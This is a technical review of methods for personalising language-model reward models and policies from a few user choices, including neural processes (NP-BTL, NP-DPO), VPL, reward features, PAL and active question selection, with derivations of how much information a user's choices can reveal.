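3. Run both responses of each target choice through the modulated language model to get their probabilities, and do the same with the reference policy, which receives no context.
4. Increase the DPO objective, with π(*y* | *x*, *C*) in place of π(*y* | *x*), adjusting the language model, the linear maps and the encoder together.

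The derivation of DPO still works. The intractable term now depends on the context set as well as the prompt, but both are the same for the two responses, so the term still cancels.

Kobalczyk and colleagues chose Gemma-2B as the language model because it is small enough to train on a single A100 graphics card. To save memory, they trained it through LoRA, which learns corrections to the model's weight matrices, with a rank of 512. This rank is high enough that the correction to a square matrix with 2,048 rows has half as many trainable numbers as the matrix itself. All users share these corrections. Memory also limited the context sets to at most six choices during training. It limited the target sets to eight choices according to the main text, or nine according to the appendix.

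The NP-DPO experiments use a β of 0.05, which sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference policy. For the model to predict a choice with 73% confidence, the implicit rewards of the two responses must differ by 1, so with this β their log-ratios must differ by 20. The odds between the two responses must therefore be about 485 million times those under the reference policy. Small changes per token can produce a factor this large, because the probability of a long response is a product over many tokens. If all of the change fell on one response of 200 tokens, it would average 0.1 nats per token.

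Adapting the trained policy to a new user requires no gradient steps. The encoder computes *z* once, the linear maps produce the scales and shifts, and generation takes little more compute than usual. But the encoder relies on embeddings from Llama-3-8B, so adapting the 2-billion-parameter model requires running a model four times as large on the user's choices.

### Learning which way a user leans

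The synthetic test used the two kinds of user described earlier, who agree about small numbers but disagree about large ones. The ordinary BTL model learned a flat reward for numbers above 0.5. Distributional preference learning correctly found more variation there but could not distinguish between the two kinds of user. Given ten choices, NP-BTL recovered the shape of each kind of user's reward function.

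A perfect learner would have an average accuracy of 1 − (1/4)(1/2<sup>n</sup>) after seeing *n* of a user's choices. Half of the pairs are conflicting, and the simulated users never make mistakes, so a single conflicting pair in the context set is enough to identify the kind of user. The probability that *n* choices include no conflicting pair is 1/2<sup>n</sup>. In that case the best possible accuracy is the 75% ceiling for a single reward function, and otherwise it is 100%.

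| Choices in the context set | NP-BTL | Perfect learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.2% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 88.2% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| 10 | 97.2% | over 99.9% |

NP-BTL clearly adapted, but it needed about three choices to learn what a perfect learner would learn from one. The appendix lists a maximum of 50 training updates for this test, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

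The appendix also gives the range of the numbers as −1 to 1, while the main text gives it as 0 to 1. With the appendix's range, only an eighth of the pairs would be conflicting, and a single reward function could be right almost 94% of the time. NP-BTL's accuracy of 75.2% without any context fits the main text's range.

### Helpfulness or honesty

For text, Kobalczyk and colleagues used UltraFeedback, with half of the simulated users choosing by helpfulness and half by honesty. The models received the responses and the choices but not GPT-4's scores. The researchers kept only pairs on which helpfulness and honesty conflicted, with 28,763 for training, 3,673 for validation and 3,509 for testing.

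NP-BTL exceeded 50% accuracy, the limit for an ordinary BTL model on such data, and became more accurate for both kinds of user as the context set grew. With ten choices, it nearly matched two dedicated BTL models, one trained only on helpfulness users' choices and the other only on honesty users' choices. NP-DPO's implicit reward produced similar results.

This test was more demanding than VPL's in one respect. NP-BTL's context choices came from the test pairs, whereas VPL's came from a fixed survey, so NP-BTL's encoder had to interpret responses that were not in its training data. Kobalczyk and colleagues say their approach generalises VPL, which they describe as limited to a fixed number of choices, though VPL had also handled between two and eight. They did not run VPL on their data, so the results don't show which encoder is better.

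The test was very easy in another respect. If every pair is conflicting, the honesty users' choices are the exact reverse of the helpfulness users' choices, so one reward function can serve both groups if the model flips its sign for one of them. The context set only has to show which sign to use, and in principle one choice is enough for that. More choices help NP-BTL because it has to infer from the text alone which response is more honest or helpful. It sometimes gets this wrong, and each mistake matters less when there are more choices.

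A sign flip is also the only thing that training can reward here. A decoder that ignored *z* could not exceed 50% accuracy, so training pushes the model to use it. Kim and Kim later found that VPL's reward model stopped using *z* on data where many choices could be predicted without it. NP-BTL has no KL term, but its decoder also receives the whole response, so in principle it too could learn one reward function for all users on such data. Accuracy did fall when Kobalczyk and colleagues lowered the share of conflicting pairs in training to half.

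Some of the pairs counted as conflicting may also involve no real conflict. If two responses tie on helpfulness, the paper's formula for a helpfulness user's choice picks the second by default. If the second is also less honest, the pair counts as conflicting, and the user appears to prefer a response that is less honest and no more helpful. The number of such pairs is unclear. Poddar and colleagues removed ties and kept only about 4,000 conflicting pairs from UltraFeedback, compared with almost 36,000 here, but differences in how the two groups sampled the pairs could also explain the gap.

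### What the dedicated models show

Kobalczyk and colleagues present the dedicated models as an upper bound, because training them requires knowing which kind of user made each choice. Each dedicated model was trained on thousands of choices from one kind of user, while NP-BTL was trained on the same pairs with choices from both kinds. A new user's ten choices only had to indicate which of the reward functions NP-BTL had already learned fit that user, so the near-match does not show that ten choices can replace a large training set.

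The experiment did not include a general model fine-tuned on the same ten choices, which would be a fairer competitor. Such a model may do much worse than the dedicated models, or it may do better than NP-BTL for a user who differs from everyone in the training data.

The conditions would also be hard to reproduce with real people. Selecting only conflicting pairs requires knowing in advance what kinds of user there are and how each would choose, but this is unknown when the context is hidden. Every simulated user followed their rule without error, and each supplied 20 targets, nearly as many choices as the median PRISM user made in total. Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a simple dataset and a small language model, and they propose future work on actively choosing informative pairs.

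### Three kinds of user, and mixtures

A further experiment added a third kind of user, who chooses by truthfulness. The researchers kept only pairs on which one kind of user disagrees with the other two, which left 27,475 for training. A single reward function can do better here than before, because predicting the majority's choice on every pair is right for two users in three. But identifying the user is harder, because a choice reveals the user's kind only when that kind disagrees with the other two. Otherwise, the user could be either of the two kinds that agree.

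With ten choices, NP-BTL matched the models dedicated to each kind of user. The user embeddings for helpfulness formed a distinct cluster, but those for honesty and truthfulness were less clearly separated. Kobalczyk and colleagues suggest this is because honesty and truthfulness are similar in meaning, so the two kinds of user often make the same choices. They also trained NP-DPO on the three kinds of user and drew similar conclusions from its implicit rewards.

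One extension replaced distinct kinds of user with a continuum. Each user's reward was a weighted sum of helpfulness and honesty, with weights *w* and 1 − *w*. A choice only narrows the range of possible weights. Suppose response A scores 5 for helpfulness and 2 for honesty, and response B scores 3 for both. A user prefers A if 5*w* + 2(1 − *w*) is greater than 3, which means that *w* is greater than 1/3. Choosing A therefore rules out weights below 1/3, but it doesn't distinguish a weight of 0.4 from a weight of 0.9.

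NP-BTL's accuracy rose with more context across the whole range of weights, and also with mixtures of three qualities. Kobalczyk and colleagues conclude that the model achieves "truly personalisable, user-level alignment". That is a strong claim to base on users who differ in one or two numbers. The weights also came from a distribution that favours the extremes. With two qualities, 41% of users put at least nine-tenths of the weight on one of them, and only 13% had a weight between 0.4 and 0.6. Still, the experiment does show that the encoder can do more than sort users into two groups.

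The continuous test covered only the reward model, and no experiment examines NP-DPO's outputs, although the paper's abstract describes language models "generating outputs over a continuum of behavioural modes".

### Other ways to condition a policy on a user

Kobalczyk and colleagues describe FiLM as a prototype. The earlier *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) places the user embedding in front of the prompt, as if it were a few extra tokens, and trains the language model with a version of DPO. Part of the loss replaces every user's identifier with 0, which also trains a generic policy. Putting the embedding in front of the prompt leaves the network's layers untouched, but the model has to carry the information about the user forward from those extra tokens. FiLM applies that information directly in every attention block.

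Kim and Kim's reward models provide some evidence on whether scaling and shifting helps. On clean data with four kinds of user, it barely changed the accuracy of their larger model, which was 62.2% with it and 62.1% without. But when they flipped a quarter of the choices, their smaller model's accuracy was 61.4% with it and 58.1% without. They also wrote down an objective for a policy that depends on *z*, but reported no results for such a policy.

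More recent designs generate an entire LoRA correction for each user. In *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026), a network compresses the user's text into an embedding, and small two-layer networks turn the embedding into the matrices *A* and *B* for each part of the language model. The user's phone does this calculation once and can then delete the generating networks, keeping only the correction. *WASP* (2026) uses a transformer that reads the user's history token by token, without first compressing it into one vector. Its output for every *B* matrix starts at zero, so the correction leaves the model unchanged at the start of training.

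A LoRA correction is more flexible than FiLM. FiLM uses 2*d* numbers per attention block to scale and shift a vector of *d* features, and each number affects a single feature. A rank-*r* LoRA correction to one *d*-by-*d* matrix uses 2*dr* numbers and can mix features. But the generating network then has more to learn from the same few choices, so the extra flexibility is not necessarily an advantage.

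### Whether implicit accuracy carries over to text

The accuracy measure for NP-DPO's implicit reward compares two existing responses only by how much their probabilities have changed relative to the reference policy, so the policy doesn't need to generate any text.

A policy can do well on this measure and still write the wrong kind of response. Suppose the reference policy gives the chosen response a log-probability of −100 and the rejected one −90, and the adapted policy gives them −98 and −91. The chosen response has become more probable and the rejected one less, so the implicit reward ranks them correctly. But the adapted policy is still about 1,100 times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one. The measure also leaves out every other response the policy could write.

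In the original DPO experiments, Rafailov and colleagues had already used GPT-4 to compare the trained model's summaries and chatbot replies with a baseline's. Kobalczyk and colleagues could similarly have asked a judge whether NP-DPO's replies became more honest after the model was given a context set from a user who prefers honesty.

Later studies judged text from policies that depend on a vector for each user, but not text from NP-DPO. *Disentangling Preference Representation and Text Generation for Efficient Individual Preference Alignment* (2024) steers a language model with a latent variable. In a human evaluation of 688 summaries, the steered model's win rate was 63.3%, compared with 54.8% for ordinary DPO. The judges applied a general standard of quality, so the result shows that steering this way can produce good summaries, but not that they suit particular people.

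Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) came closer to running the missing test in *POPI*. They trained policies based on three existing methods, LoRe, PAL-A and PAL-B, in which one extra token carries a learned user embedding. They compared these with their own method, POPI, which instead describes each user in a short written summary. All the users were simulated. In the ELIX dataset they want explanations at one of five education levels, in Review they prefer different tones and lengths for media reviews, and in Roleplay they have more complex personas.

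GPT-4o was given the persona and chose between the adapted policy's response and the unadapted model's, picking the one that suited the persona better. Chen and colleagues also measured accuracy as they did for NP-DPO, with the unadapted model as the reference policy. In the table, the first figure is this accuracy and the second is the adapted policy's win rate. The unadapted model would score 50% on both.

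| Policy | ELIX | Review | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 63.3% / 51.0% | 83.5% / 67.8% | 66.8% / 65.3% |
| PAL-A | 61.2% / 51.3% | 91.2% / 78.7% | 66.6% / 28.4% |
| PAL-B | 64.8% / 51.7% | 92.5% / 78.4% | 66.9% / 33.0% |
| POPI | 80.1% / 64.0% | 95.8% / 88.1% | 72.4% / 70.1% |

On Review, the embeddings clearly improved the text. On ELIX, all three embedding policies had accuracies well above 50%, but their win rates were within the margin of error of 50%, so there is no sign that their explanations suited the users better. On Roleplay, LoRe and PAL-A had almost the same accuracy, yet GPT-4o preferred LoRe's text to the unadapted model's 65% of the time and PAL-A's only 28% of the time.

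Across all the study's methods and datasets, the correlation between accuracy and win rate was 0.80. Implicit accuracy is therefore a reasonable first check, but it can't replace reading the text a policy generates. The comparison is limited because each policy comes from a single training run, a language model judged the outputs, and Chen and colleagues were testing a rival to the embedding methods. They also describe such methods as typically needing a separate optimisation for each user, which NP-DPO's encoder avoids. It is not known how text generated by NP-DPO would fare.

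## How much a few choices can reveal about a user

However well a model adapts, it can use only the information in a user's choices. Kobalczyk and colleagues calculated this limit for a simple population after a single choice. Their result extends easily to longer context sets and to users who make mistakes, and it helps explain why adaptation improves results much more on some datasets than on others.

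### One choice

Suppose every response has a helpfulness score and an honesty score, and the two follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. Half of the users always choose the more helpful response, and half always choose the more honest one. A perfect learner is given these facts, one user's choice between two random responses, and both responses' scores. It has to infer which kind of user made the choice.

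If the chosen response is better on only one of the two scores, the user must care about that score. If it is better on both, either kind of user would have chosen it, so the learner can only guess and will be wrong half of the time. The error rate is therefore half the probability that both scores favour the same response.

To find that probability, let *X*<sub>0</sub> and *X*<sub>1</sub> be the differences between the two responses in helpfulness and honesty. They also have correlation ρ, so apart from a common scale one can write

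$$X_0 = U, \qquad X_1 = \rho U + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,V$$

where *U* and *V* are independent standard normal variables. The point (*U*, *V*) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The directions in which both differences are positive form a wedge with an angle of π/2 + arcsin ρ, out of a full circle of 2π. A wedge of the same size contains the directions in which both are negative. Adding the two and halving the result gives the error rate:

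$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}$$

When the correlation ρ between the helpfulness and honesty scores is −1, the more helpful response is always the less honest one, so a single choice identifies which kind of user made it without error. The error rate is 25% when the scores are uncorrelated and about 37% when ρ = 0.7. When ρ = 1, it is 50%, because both kinds of user always choose the same response.

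The conflict rate *c*, the share of pairs on which the two kinds of user disagree, is 1 minus the probability that both scores favour the same response. The error is therefore (1 − *c*)/2. This formula doesn't depend on the normal distribution, and it holds for any two equally common kinds of user who never make mistakes.

### Several choices

The published formula covers only one choice, and the extension below is simple arithmetic that doesn't appear in the paper. After *n* independent choices, a perfect learner still has to guess only if none of the pairs was conflicting, so its error is

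$$\mathcal{E}_n = \frac{(1-c)^n}{2}$$

| Correlation of the scores | Conflict rate | Error after 1 choice | After 3 choices | After 10 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.7 | 75% | 13% | 0.8% | under 0.001% |
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.05% |
| 0.7 | 25% | 37% | 21% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 43% | 31% | 11% |
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Mistaking one kind of user for the other only matters on conflicting pairs. The best possible accuracy on new pairs is therefore

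$$1 - \frac{c\,(1-c)^n}{2}$$

With no choices, the best possible accuracy is 1 − *c*/2, the ceiling for a single reward function, where *c* is the conflict rate. The first choice raises it by *c*²/2. The gain depends on *c*² because the context pair must be conflicting to reveal anything about the user, and the target pair must be conflicting for that information to help. The first choice adds 50 percentage points at a conflict rate of 100%, 12.5 points at 50%, about 3 points at 25%, and only 0.5 points at 10%. Tests that contain only conflicting pairs therefore greatly exaggerate how much one choice helps on ordinary data.

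In the synthetic test of NP-BTL, where *c* is 0.5, the model fell well short of this ceiling. After three choices, for example, its accuracy was 88.2% instead of 96.9%. Solving the formula for *n* shows that a perfect learner would need about 0.3, 1.1, 2.0 and 3.2 choices to reach the accuracy NP-BTL reached after one, three, five and ten. The model therefore needed roughly three times as many choices as a perfect learner in each case.

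These simulated users never made mistakes, so the missing information was in the data. Without any context, the model also reached its ceiling of 75%, so it had learned the preferences that all users share. The shortfall must therefore come from how it encodes the choices or uses the resulting embedding.

NP-BTL did better in a test with the two normally distributed scores. Kobalczyk and colleagues trained four versions, with correlations between the scores of −1, −0.7, 0 and 0.7, and gave each version a single choice. All four came close to the optimal error, although those trained on more strongly correlated scores made more errors. The network and training schedule were essentially the same in both tests. The difference may be because the inputs here include both scores, which directly show whether a pair is conflicting. In the other test, the model had to learn where the two kinds of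 user start to disagree.

### Users who make mistakes

Now suppose that users pick the response they like less 20% of the time. A conflicting pair no longer settles the matter, but it makes one kind of user four times as likely relative to the other. After one such pair the learner is wrong 20% of the time. A second doesn't help, because two answers that point in opposite directions cancel out. With three, the learner is wrong if at least two of the answers were mistakes:

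$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

The error is thus about 10% after three choices on conflicting pairs, and about 6% after five. If only a quarter of pairs are conflicting, a user has to make 12 choices on average to provide three useful ones.

Mistakes also limit how well anyone can predict a user's other choices. If 20% of the target choices are mistakes, a learner that knows the user's preferences exactly will still be only 80% accurate. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset of simulated users who choose between answers to questions about food, according to how much they like spicy and vegetarian dishes. The simulated choices are so noisy that even a method given each user's exact tastes would be only 66% accurate. An accuracy in the sixties on real people's choices could be close to the limit or far below it. To tell which, one would need to know how often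 people make the same choice when asked twice.

### Conflicting pairs in training and in the context set

Kobalczyk and colleagues also studied the conflict rate in text data. They trained three NP-BTL models on users who choose by helpfulness or honesty. The training sets were the same size, but conflicting pairs made up 50% of one, 75% of another and 100% of the third. The team then varied the share of conflicting pairs in the context sets and measured accuracy on conflicting pairs only.

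All three models became less accurate as conflicting pairs became rarer in the context, as the formula predicts. The model trained at a conflict rate of 50% was also significantly worse than the other two. A shortage of informative context sets doesn't seem to be the main reason. The training contexts contained between zero and ten choices, and at a conflict rate of 50% about 82% of them would have included at least one conflicting pair, compared with 91% at a rate of 100%. (The remaining 9% were empty.)

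A bigger difference is in the training targets. At a conflict rate of 50%, the model can predict half of them without knowing anything about the user, and it has only half as many conflicting pairs to learn how the two kinds of user differ. Kobalczyk and colleagues similarly conclude that such data may give too weak a training signal. Agreement between users therefore makes a new user's choices less informative and also makes the model worse at interpreting the informative ones.

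### Choosing informative questions

A system that selects which pairs to show a user can do better than one that relies on random pairs. The usual criterion is information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the user:

$$I(v; z \mid C) = H(z \mid C) - \mathbb{E}_{v}\big[H(z \mid C, v)\big]$$

Here *C* is the context set so far, *v* is the answer to a possible next question, and *z* describes the user. The entropy *H* measures uncertainty. It is 1 bit when two possibilities are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain.

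Suppose the two kinds of user are equally likely, and helpfulness users pick the first response in a pair 90% of the time while honesty users pick it 10% of the time. Either answer makes the learner 90% sure of the user's kind, a gain of 0.53 bits. For another pair, where both kinds pick the first response half of the time, the answer is just as hard to predict but the gain is zero. A simpler rule, choosing the pair with the least predictable answer, would rate the two pairs equally.

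Poddar and colleagues applied this criterion to their variational reward model, VPL. Their procedure draws many random batches of two to eight questions and runs the encoder on every possible set of answers to each batch (256 sets for eight questions). It then keeps the batch with the highest information gain. The search happens once, after training, so every new user gets the same questions regardless of their answers.

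In the simulated control tasks, asking informative questions achieved the same performance as asking twice as many random ones. The paper's appendix reports a larger reduction, from about eight random questions to about two chosen ones. Poddar and colleagues suggest using the method with language models but did not test this. Their calculation also treats all possible answers as equally likely. When everyone agrees on a pair, it gives half of the weight to an answer that no user would give, so it could overestimate how informative the pair is.

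### Learning during a conversation

In *T-POP*, by Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a frozen language model writes two responses to each prompt, and the user picks one. A small reward network then trains on all of the user's choices so far.

To write the first response, the method repeatedly picks the token with the highest sum of the language model's probability and the network's reward. For the second, it adds a bonus for tokens whose reward is uncertain, judged by how much they differ from what it has already compared. The first response is meant to please the user as much as possible, while the second is meant to be both good and informative.

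Qu and colleagues used GPT-4o as the simulated user, with instructions to prefer creative, verbose, concise or uplifting text. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, scored the results. In one test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a preference for concise text, the scores were as follows:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 0.39 |
| Preference stated in the prompt | 0.44 |
| T-POP after 5 choices | 0.56 |
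| T-POP after 10 choices | 0.63 |
| T-POP after convergence | 0.66 |
| Amulet, a method that doesn't learn from the user's choices | 0.67 |

Scores generally peaked after 40 to 60 choices. T-POP scored 14.7% higher than Amulet on average across three language models and all four preferences, although the two were almost equal on Llama. GPT-4o chose T-POP's text over the unadapted model's in 94.2% of comparisons. Stating the preference in the prompt achieved about 89%, which suggests these preferences were easy to satisfy once known.

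The choice of questions made a clear difference. After 20 choices, T-POP scored 0.64 with its uncertainty bonus, but 0.51 when the second response was a random sample from the unadapted model. It scored only 0.53 when the bonus instead favored tokens about which the language model itself was uncertain. As in the example with two pairs, an outcome that is hard to predict may reveal little about the user.

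Qu and colleagues tested T-POP with some of the user's choices reversed, and the results make it less clear how much it learned from the user. Reversing 30% of the choices barely lowered the score, from 0.656 to 0.649, which they take as evidence of robustness. With half of the choices reversed, the score was still 0.610, compared with 0.451 for an untrained reward network. Choices that are wrong half of the time contain no information about what the user prefers, yet the gain over the untrained network was more than three quarters of the gain with no choices reversed. Even with 90% reversed, which should have taught the network to prefer long-winded text, the score was 0.493. The paper gives a single score for each noise level, so chance may have played a part. If it didn't, much of the gain in this test came from something other than the user's preferences.

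T-POP also starts with an untrained reward network for each user, so it has no prior knowledge of how people differ. A perfect learner that knew the four possible preferences in advance could identify the user's from error-free answers to two well-chosen questions.

### Beyond two kinds of user

Real users fall into more than two or four kinds. One choice has two possible outcomes, so it provides at most 1 bit, and *n* choices can distinguish at most 2<sup>n</sup> kinds of user. Three choices can distinguish at most eight kinds, and only if each question splits the remaining possibilities evenly.

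Selecting the questions matters even more when preferences vary continuously. For the simulated users who weigh helpfulness against honesty, each choice places the user's weight above or below some threshold. Suppose the weights are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and users make no errors. If the thresholds are also drawn uniformly at random, the range of weights still possible after *n* choices has an average width of 2/(*n* + 2), which is a sixth of the original range after ten choices. If each question instead splits the remaining range in half, ten choices narrow it to about a thousandth. Both approaches need more choices when there is more than one weight to estimate.

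A few choices can still be enough if preferences are correlated. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) used such correlations in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*. Their simulated users had preferences about how an assistant should answer a medical, mathematical or other reasoning question. The system could ask about 15 criteria, such as the level of detail, but each user cared about only two to four of them. Five questions chosen at random would cover a third of the relevant criteria on average. The system therefore learned how the criteria correlate from other users' complete profiles, and used the answers to five questions to predict the user's other preferences.

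The resulting responses matched users' preferences 80.8% of the time on the study's alignment score, compared with 68.5% for a system trained with reinforcement learning to ask questions. Most of the gain came from the learned correlations. Adapting the questions to earlier answers saved only about one question per conversation. These users answered direct questions about what they wanted, which can reveal more than a choice between two long texts.

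Xu and colleagues provide evidence from real people who answered the World Values Survey in the United States and Britain. Their encoder resembles VPL's and describes each person with 32 numbers. They select each question by how much it should reveal about the answers to be predicted, rather than about the 32 numbers, since some differences between people may not affect those answers. They stop when the most informative remaining question is expected to reveal less than a set fraction of what the first was expected to reveal.

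On average, the system stopped after 6% of the questionnaire, which is about 8 questions counting only the statements a typical respondent answered, or 14 counting all of them. It kept 94% of the accuracy gain from using all of a person's answers, while a standard adaptive testing method kept at most 42%. If the 32 numbers varied independently, so few yes-or-no answers could not determine them. The useful differences between respondents therefore probably lie along a few dimensions. The 94% is a share of what this model could learn from a full questionnaire, and that does not include everything that matters about a person's values. With every available answer, the model's predictions were 8.7 percentage points more accurate than with another respondent's answers.

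Because many people have answered the same survey questions, a system can learn in advance which ones are informative. For open-ended requests, *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) uses a rule to decide when to stop asking questions, but according to Xu and colleagues, its method has to question the user again for every new prompt.

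## Neural processes compared with fine-tuning for each user, 2025 and 2026

A neural process adapts to a new user by running a fixed encoder on their choices. Other methods train on those choices, adjusting anywhere from two parameters to several million. Methods that adjust more parameters can fit more kinds of user, but they need more choices from each user.

| Way of adapting | Computed for a new user | Stored per user | Choices per user in tests | As choices accumulate |
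|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network pass (neural process) | An embedding, by running the encoder | 256 numbers in NP-BTL | 0 to 10 | Improves, then levels off |
| A few weights on shared features | The weights, by logistic regression or a similar fit | 2 to 128 numbers | 10 to 50 | Improves for longer, then levels off |
| Gradient steps from a learned starting point | New weights, by one or a few steps | 2 numbers in the main example | 50, or about three conversations | Depends on how many weights the steps can change |
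| A separate LoRA | Millions of weights, by a training run | About 17 million numbers | Rarely tested | Can keep improving |

### What each user costs

Suppose each user of a language model with 128 weight matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 gets a LoRA correction of rank 16. Each weight matrix needs two thin matrices of 65,536 numbers, for a total of 16.8 million numbers per user. At 16 bits per number, that is about 34 megabytes for one user and 34 terabytes for a million users. NP-BTL's embedding of 256 numbers takes up 512 bytes per user, or about 0.5 gigabytes for a million users. A user described by 32 weights needs 64 bytes.

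Graphics memory is a tighter limit than disk space, since 34 terabytes fits on a couple of large hard drives. An 80-gigabyte card that holds an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits has 64 gigabytes left, enough for about 1,900 users' corrections at a time if nothing else uses the space. The embeddings of a million users would fit easily in the same space.

Fine-tuning also takes more computation than encoding, which needs 20 runs of the language model for ten choices. If fine-tuning goes through the same 20 responses ten times, and each training pass takes two to three times as much computation as running the model, it takes as much computation as 400 to 600 runs. When the user makes another choice, a LoRA needs further training, while the neural process needs two more runs of the language model and one of the small encoder. NP-BTL's attention layer also needs the codes of the earlier choices,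 which add 5 kilobytes for ten choices.

### Why an embedding levels off

After training, a neural process's decoder can produce only a fixed family of reward functions, one for each value of the embedding *z*. More choices help locate the user within that family but don't expand it. Each new choice also has less weight in the average code, so the embedding settles. Any difference between the user's real preferences and the closest function in the family remains, however many choices the user makes.

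Suppose a model was trained only on users who choose by helpfulness or honesty, and a new user mainly wants short answers. The encoder has to place this user somewhere among the kinds of user it has learned. Even a thousand choices from this user would make the placement more stable but not correct. Fine-tuning changes the network itself, so in principle it can learn a preference that nobody in the training data had.

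The same limit applies to variational models. When Ryan and colleagues evaluated VPL, they set the spread of its distribution to zero, so each user got one fixed vector, as with NP-BTL.

A standard approximation from statistics shows when the extra flexibility pays off. If one fits *d* weights to *n* choices by maximum likelihood, errors in the weights add about *d*/(2*n*) nats to the average prediction loss, as long as *n* is much larger than *d*. Suppose a model with two weights can't quite represent a user, which costs it a permanent 0.05 nats, while a model with 32 weights can. Their extra losses are

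$$0.05 + \frac{1}{n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{16}{n}$$

At 100 choices the small model does better, with 0.06 against 0.16. The two are equal at 300 choices, and at 1,000 the larger model is clearly better, with 0.016 against 0.051. These numbers are invented, but in general a restricted method does better early on, and a flexible one may overtake it if the user keeps making choices.

### Why fine-tuning overfits ten choices

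Ten binary choices can form 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 patterns. If a reward is a weighted sum of ten or more features, weights normally exist that reproduce any given pattern exactly, even one produced by tossing a coin. With two features, the possible weights form a plane, and each choice restricts them to one side of a line through the origin. Ten such lines divide the plane into 20 sectors, so only 20 of the 1,024 patterns are possible.

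If a user's ten choices were random, a two-weight model could fit all of them only 2% of the time, so a perfect fit is some evidence that it has learned the user's preferences. A perfect fit by a LoRA with 16.8 million weights is no such evidence, because it can fit any ten choices. It may have learned only that the user likes the particular words in those ten responses. Stopping training early or penalising large changes can limit this overfitting, but it also keeps the model close to its starting point, which then has to provide most of the accuracy.

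### Reward features

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) models a user's reward as a weighted sum of functions that all users share, as in variational reward factorization. These functions, called features, are *d* outputs of a language model. Training learns the features together with a set of weights for each rater, so the data must identify which choices came from the same person. For a new user, the features stay fixed, and the user's choices only have to determine the *d* weights. Fitting them is ordinary logistic regression, which predicts each choice from the difference in features between the two responses. *LoRe* (2025) independently proposed the same architecture.

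Logistic regression has no false minima, whereas training a deep network can reach different solutions from different starting points. Logistic regression can still overfit, though. With 32 weights and ten choices, some setting of the weights will usually fit every choice, and scaling those weights up always lowers the loss further. The result then depends on when training stops or on a penalty for large weights.

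For the main experiments, Barreto and colleagues defined 13 simple properties of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs. Each simulated user liked or disliked each property, which allows 8,192 kinds of user. The model, which used Google's Gemma 1.1 2B, never received these properties and had to learn its own features from about 61,000 training examples. The team then tested it on 500 new users.

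With ten choices from each new user, a version with 32 features was about 70% accurate. Ten choices are too few to tell 8,192 kinds of user apart. Accuracy improved with more choices, but only slightly after 30, even with 128 features. The accuracy of fitting weights to fixed features therefore also levels off.

The comparisons at ten choices are some of the best evidence on overfitting:

- A network with three or five hidden layers, adapted to the same ten choices, did poorly. Barreto and colleagues think it had too many parameters for so little data.
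- Retraining only the final layer of a generic reward model gave about the same accuracy as not adapting it at all. Its features came from training that ignored who made each choice, so they apparently didn't contain the differences between users.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the ten choices as text, did no better than chance. These simulated tastes, such as a dislike of adverbs, may be unusually hard to guess from reading.

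Features that separate users thus matter as well as a small number of weights. Barreto and colleagues also derived a bound on how far a model's training loss can be from its loss on the whole population. With *m* raters who each make *n* choices, the variance in the bound is

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)$$

where *V*<sub>within</sub> is the average variation in loss among one user's choices, and *V*<sub>between</sub> is the variation in average loss from one user to another. More choices per rater reduce only the part that comes from *V*<sub>within</sub>. If both variances are 0.1, 10,000 choices from 100 raters give 0.00101, and 10,000 choices from as many raters give 0.00002, about 50 times less. For a fixed budget the bound is lowest with one choice per rater. That can't be the whole story for a model that adapts, because a single choice leaves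 nothing to test the rater's weights on. But it is a good reason to recruit many raters instead of collecting thousands of choices from a few.

The team also used the adapted model to select responses. Two larger Gemma models wrote 40 responses to each prompt, and the team used the simulated user's own formula to judge which response was better. After 30 choices from the user, the reward-feature model picked better responses than the generic model did, and its advantage grew with the number of responses available.

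### PAL: mixtures of prototypes

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, describe each user as a mixture of *K* prototypes. In one version, PAL-A, a prototype is an ideal point **p**<sub>k</sub> in a space of responses, and the user's ideal point is a weighted average:

$$\mathbf{a} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\mathbf{p}_k, \qquad w_k \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k} w_k = 1$$

The user prefers whichever response is closer to **a** after a learned network maps both into another space. The other version, PAL-B, replaces the points with functions of the prompt, so the ideal can vary between prompts. Only the *K* weights change for a new user. The weights add up to 1, so with two prototypes there is only one free number.

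The main text experiment used summaries of Reddit posts from a dataset in which most users always prefer the longer summary and a minority always prefer the shorter one. With ten choices from each new user, the larger PAL-B model was 91.6% accurate, close to its 92.8% for users in the training data. With embeddings from one of the language models tested, 20 choices were enough to match the accuracy for training users.

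According to the paper's abstract, PAL is 36% more accurate for new users than the previous best method, P-DPO, which scored about 55%. P-DPO places a user embedding in front of the prompt, but it has no procedure for learning a new user's embedding from their choices and treats all new users alike. The gap is therefore between a method that adapts to new users and one that doesn't. Users who differ only in whether they like long or short summaries are also about as easy to tell apart as users can be.

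Chen and colleagues proved a bound on the extra error for new users. Without constants and logarithms, it is of the order

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2 + DK^2}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{m}}$$

where *D* is the length of the embeddings, *N* the number of users in training and *m* the number of choices the new user makes. With two prototypes, the part that depends on *m* falls from 0.45 at ten choices to 0.14 at 100. The rest of the bound doesn't contain *m*, so only more training users can reduce it. For embeddings of 4,096 numbers it drops below 1 only with more than 16.8 million users. As a numerical guarantee the bound is useless at realistic scales, but it does show that the number of choices a new user must make depends on *K* instead of *D*.

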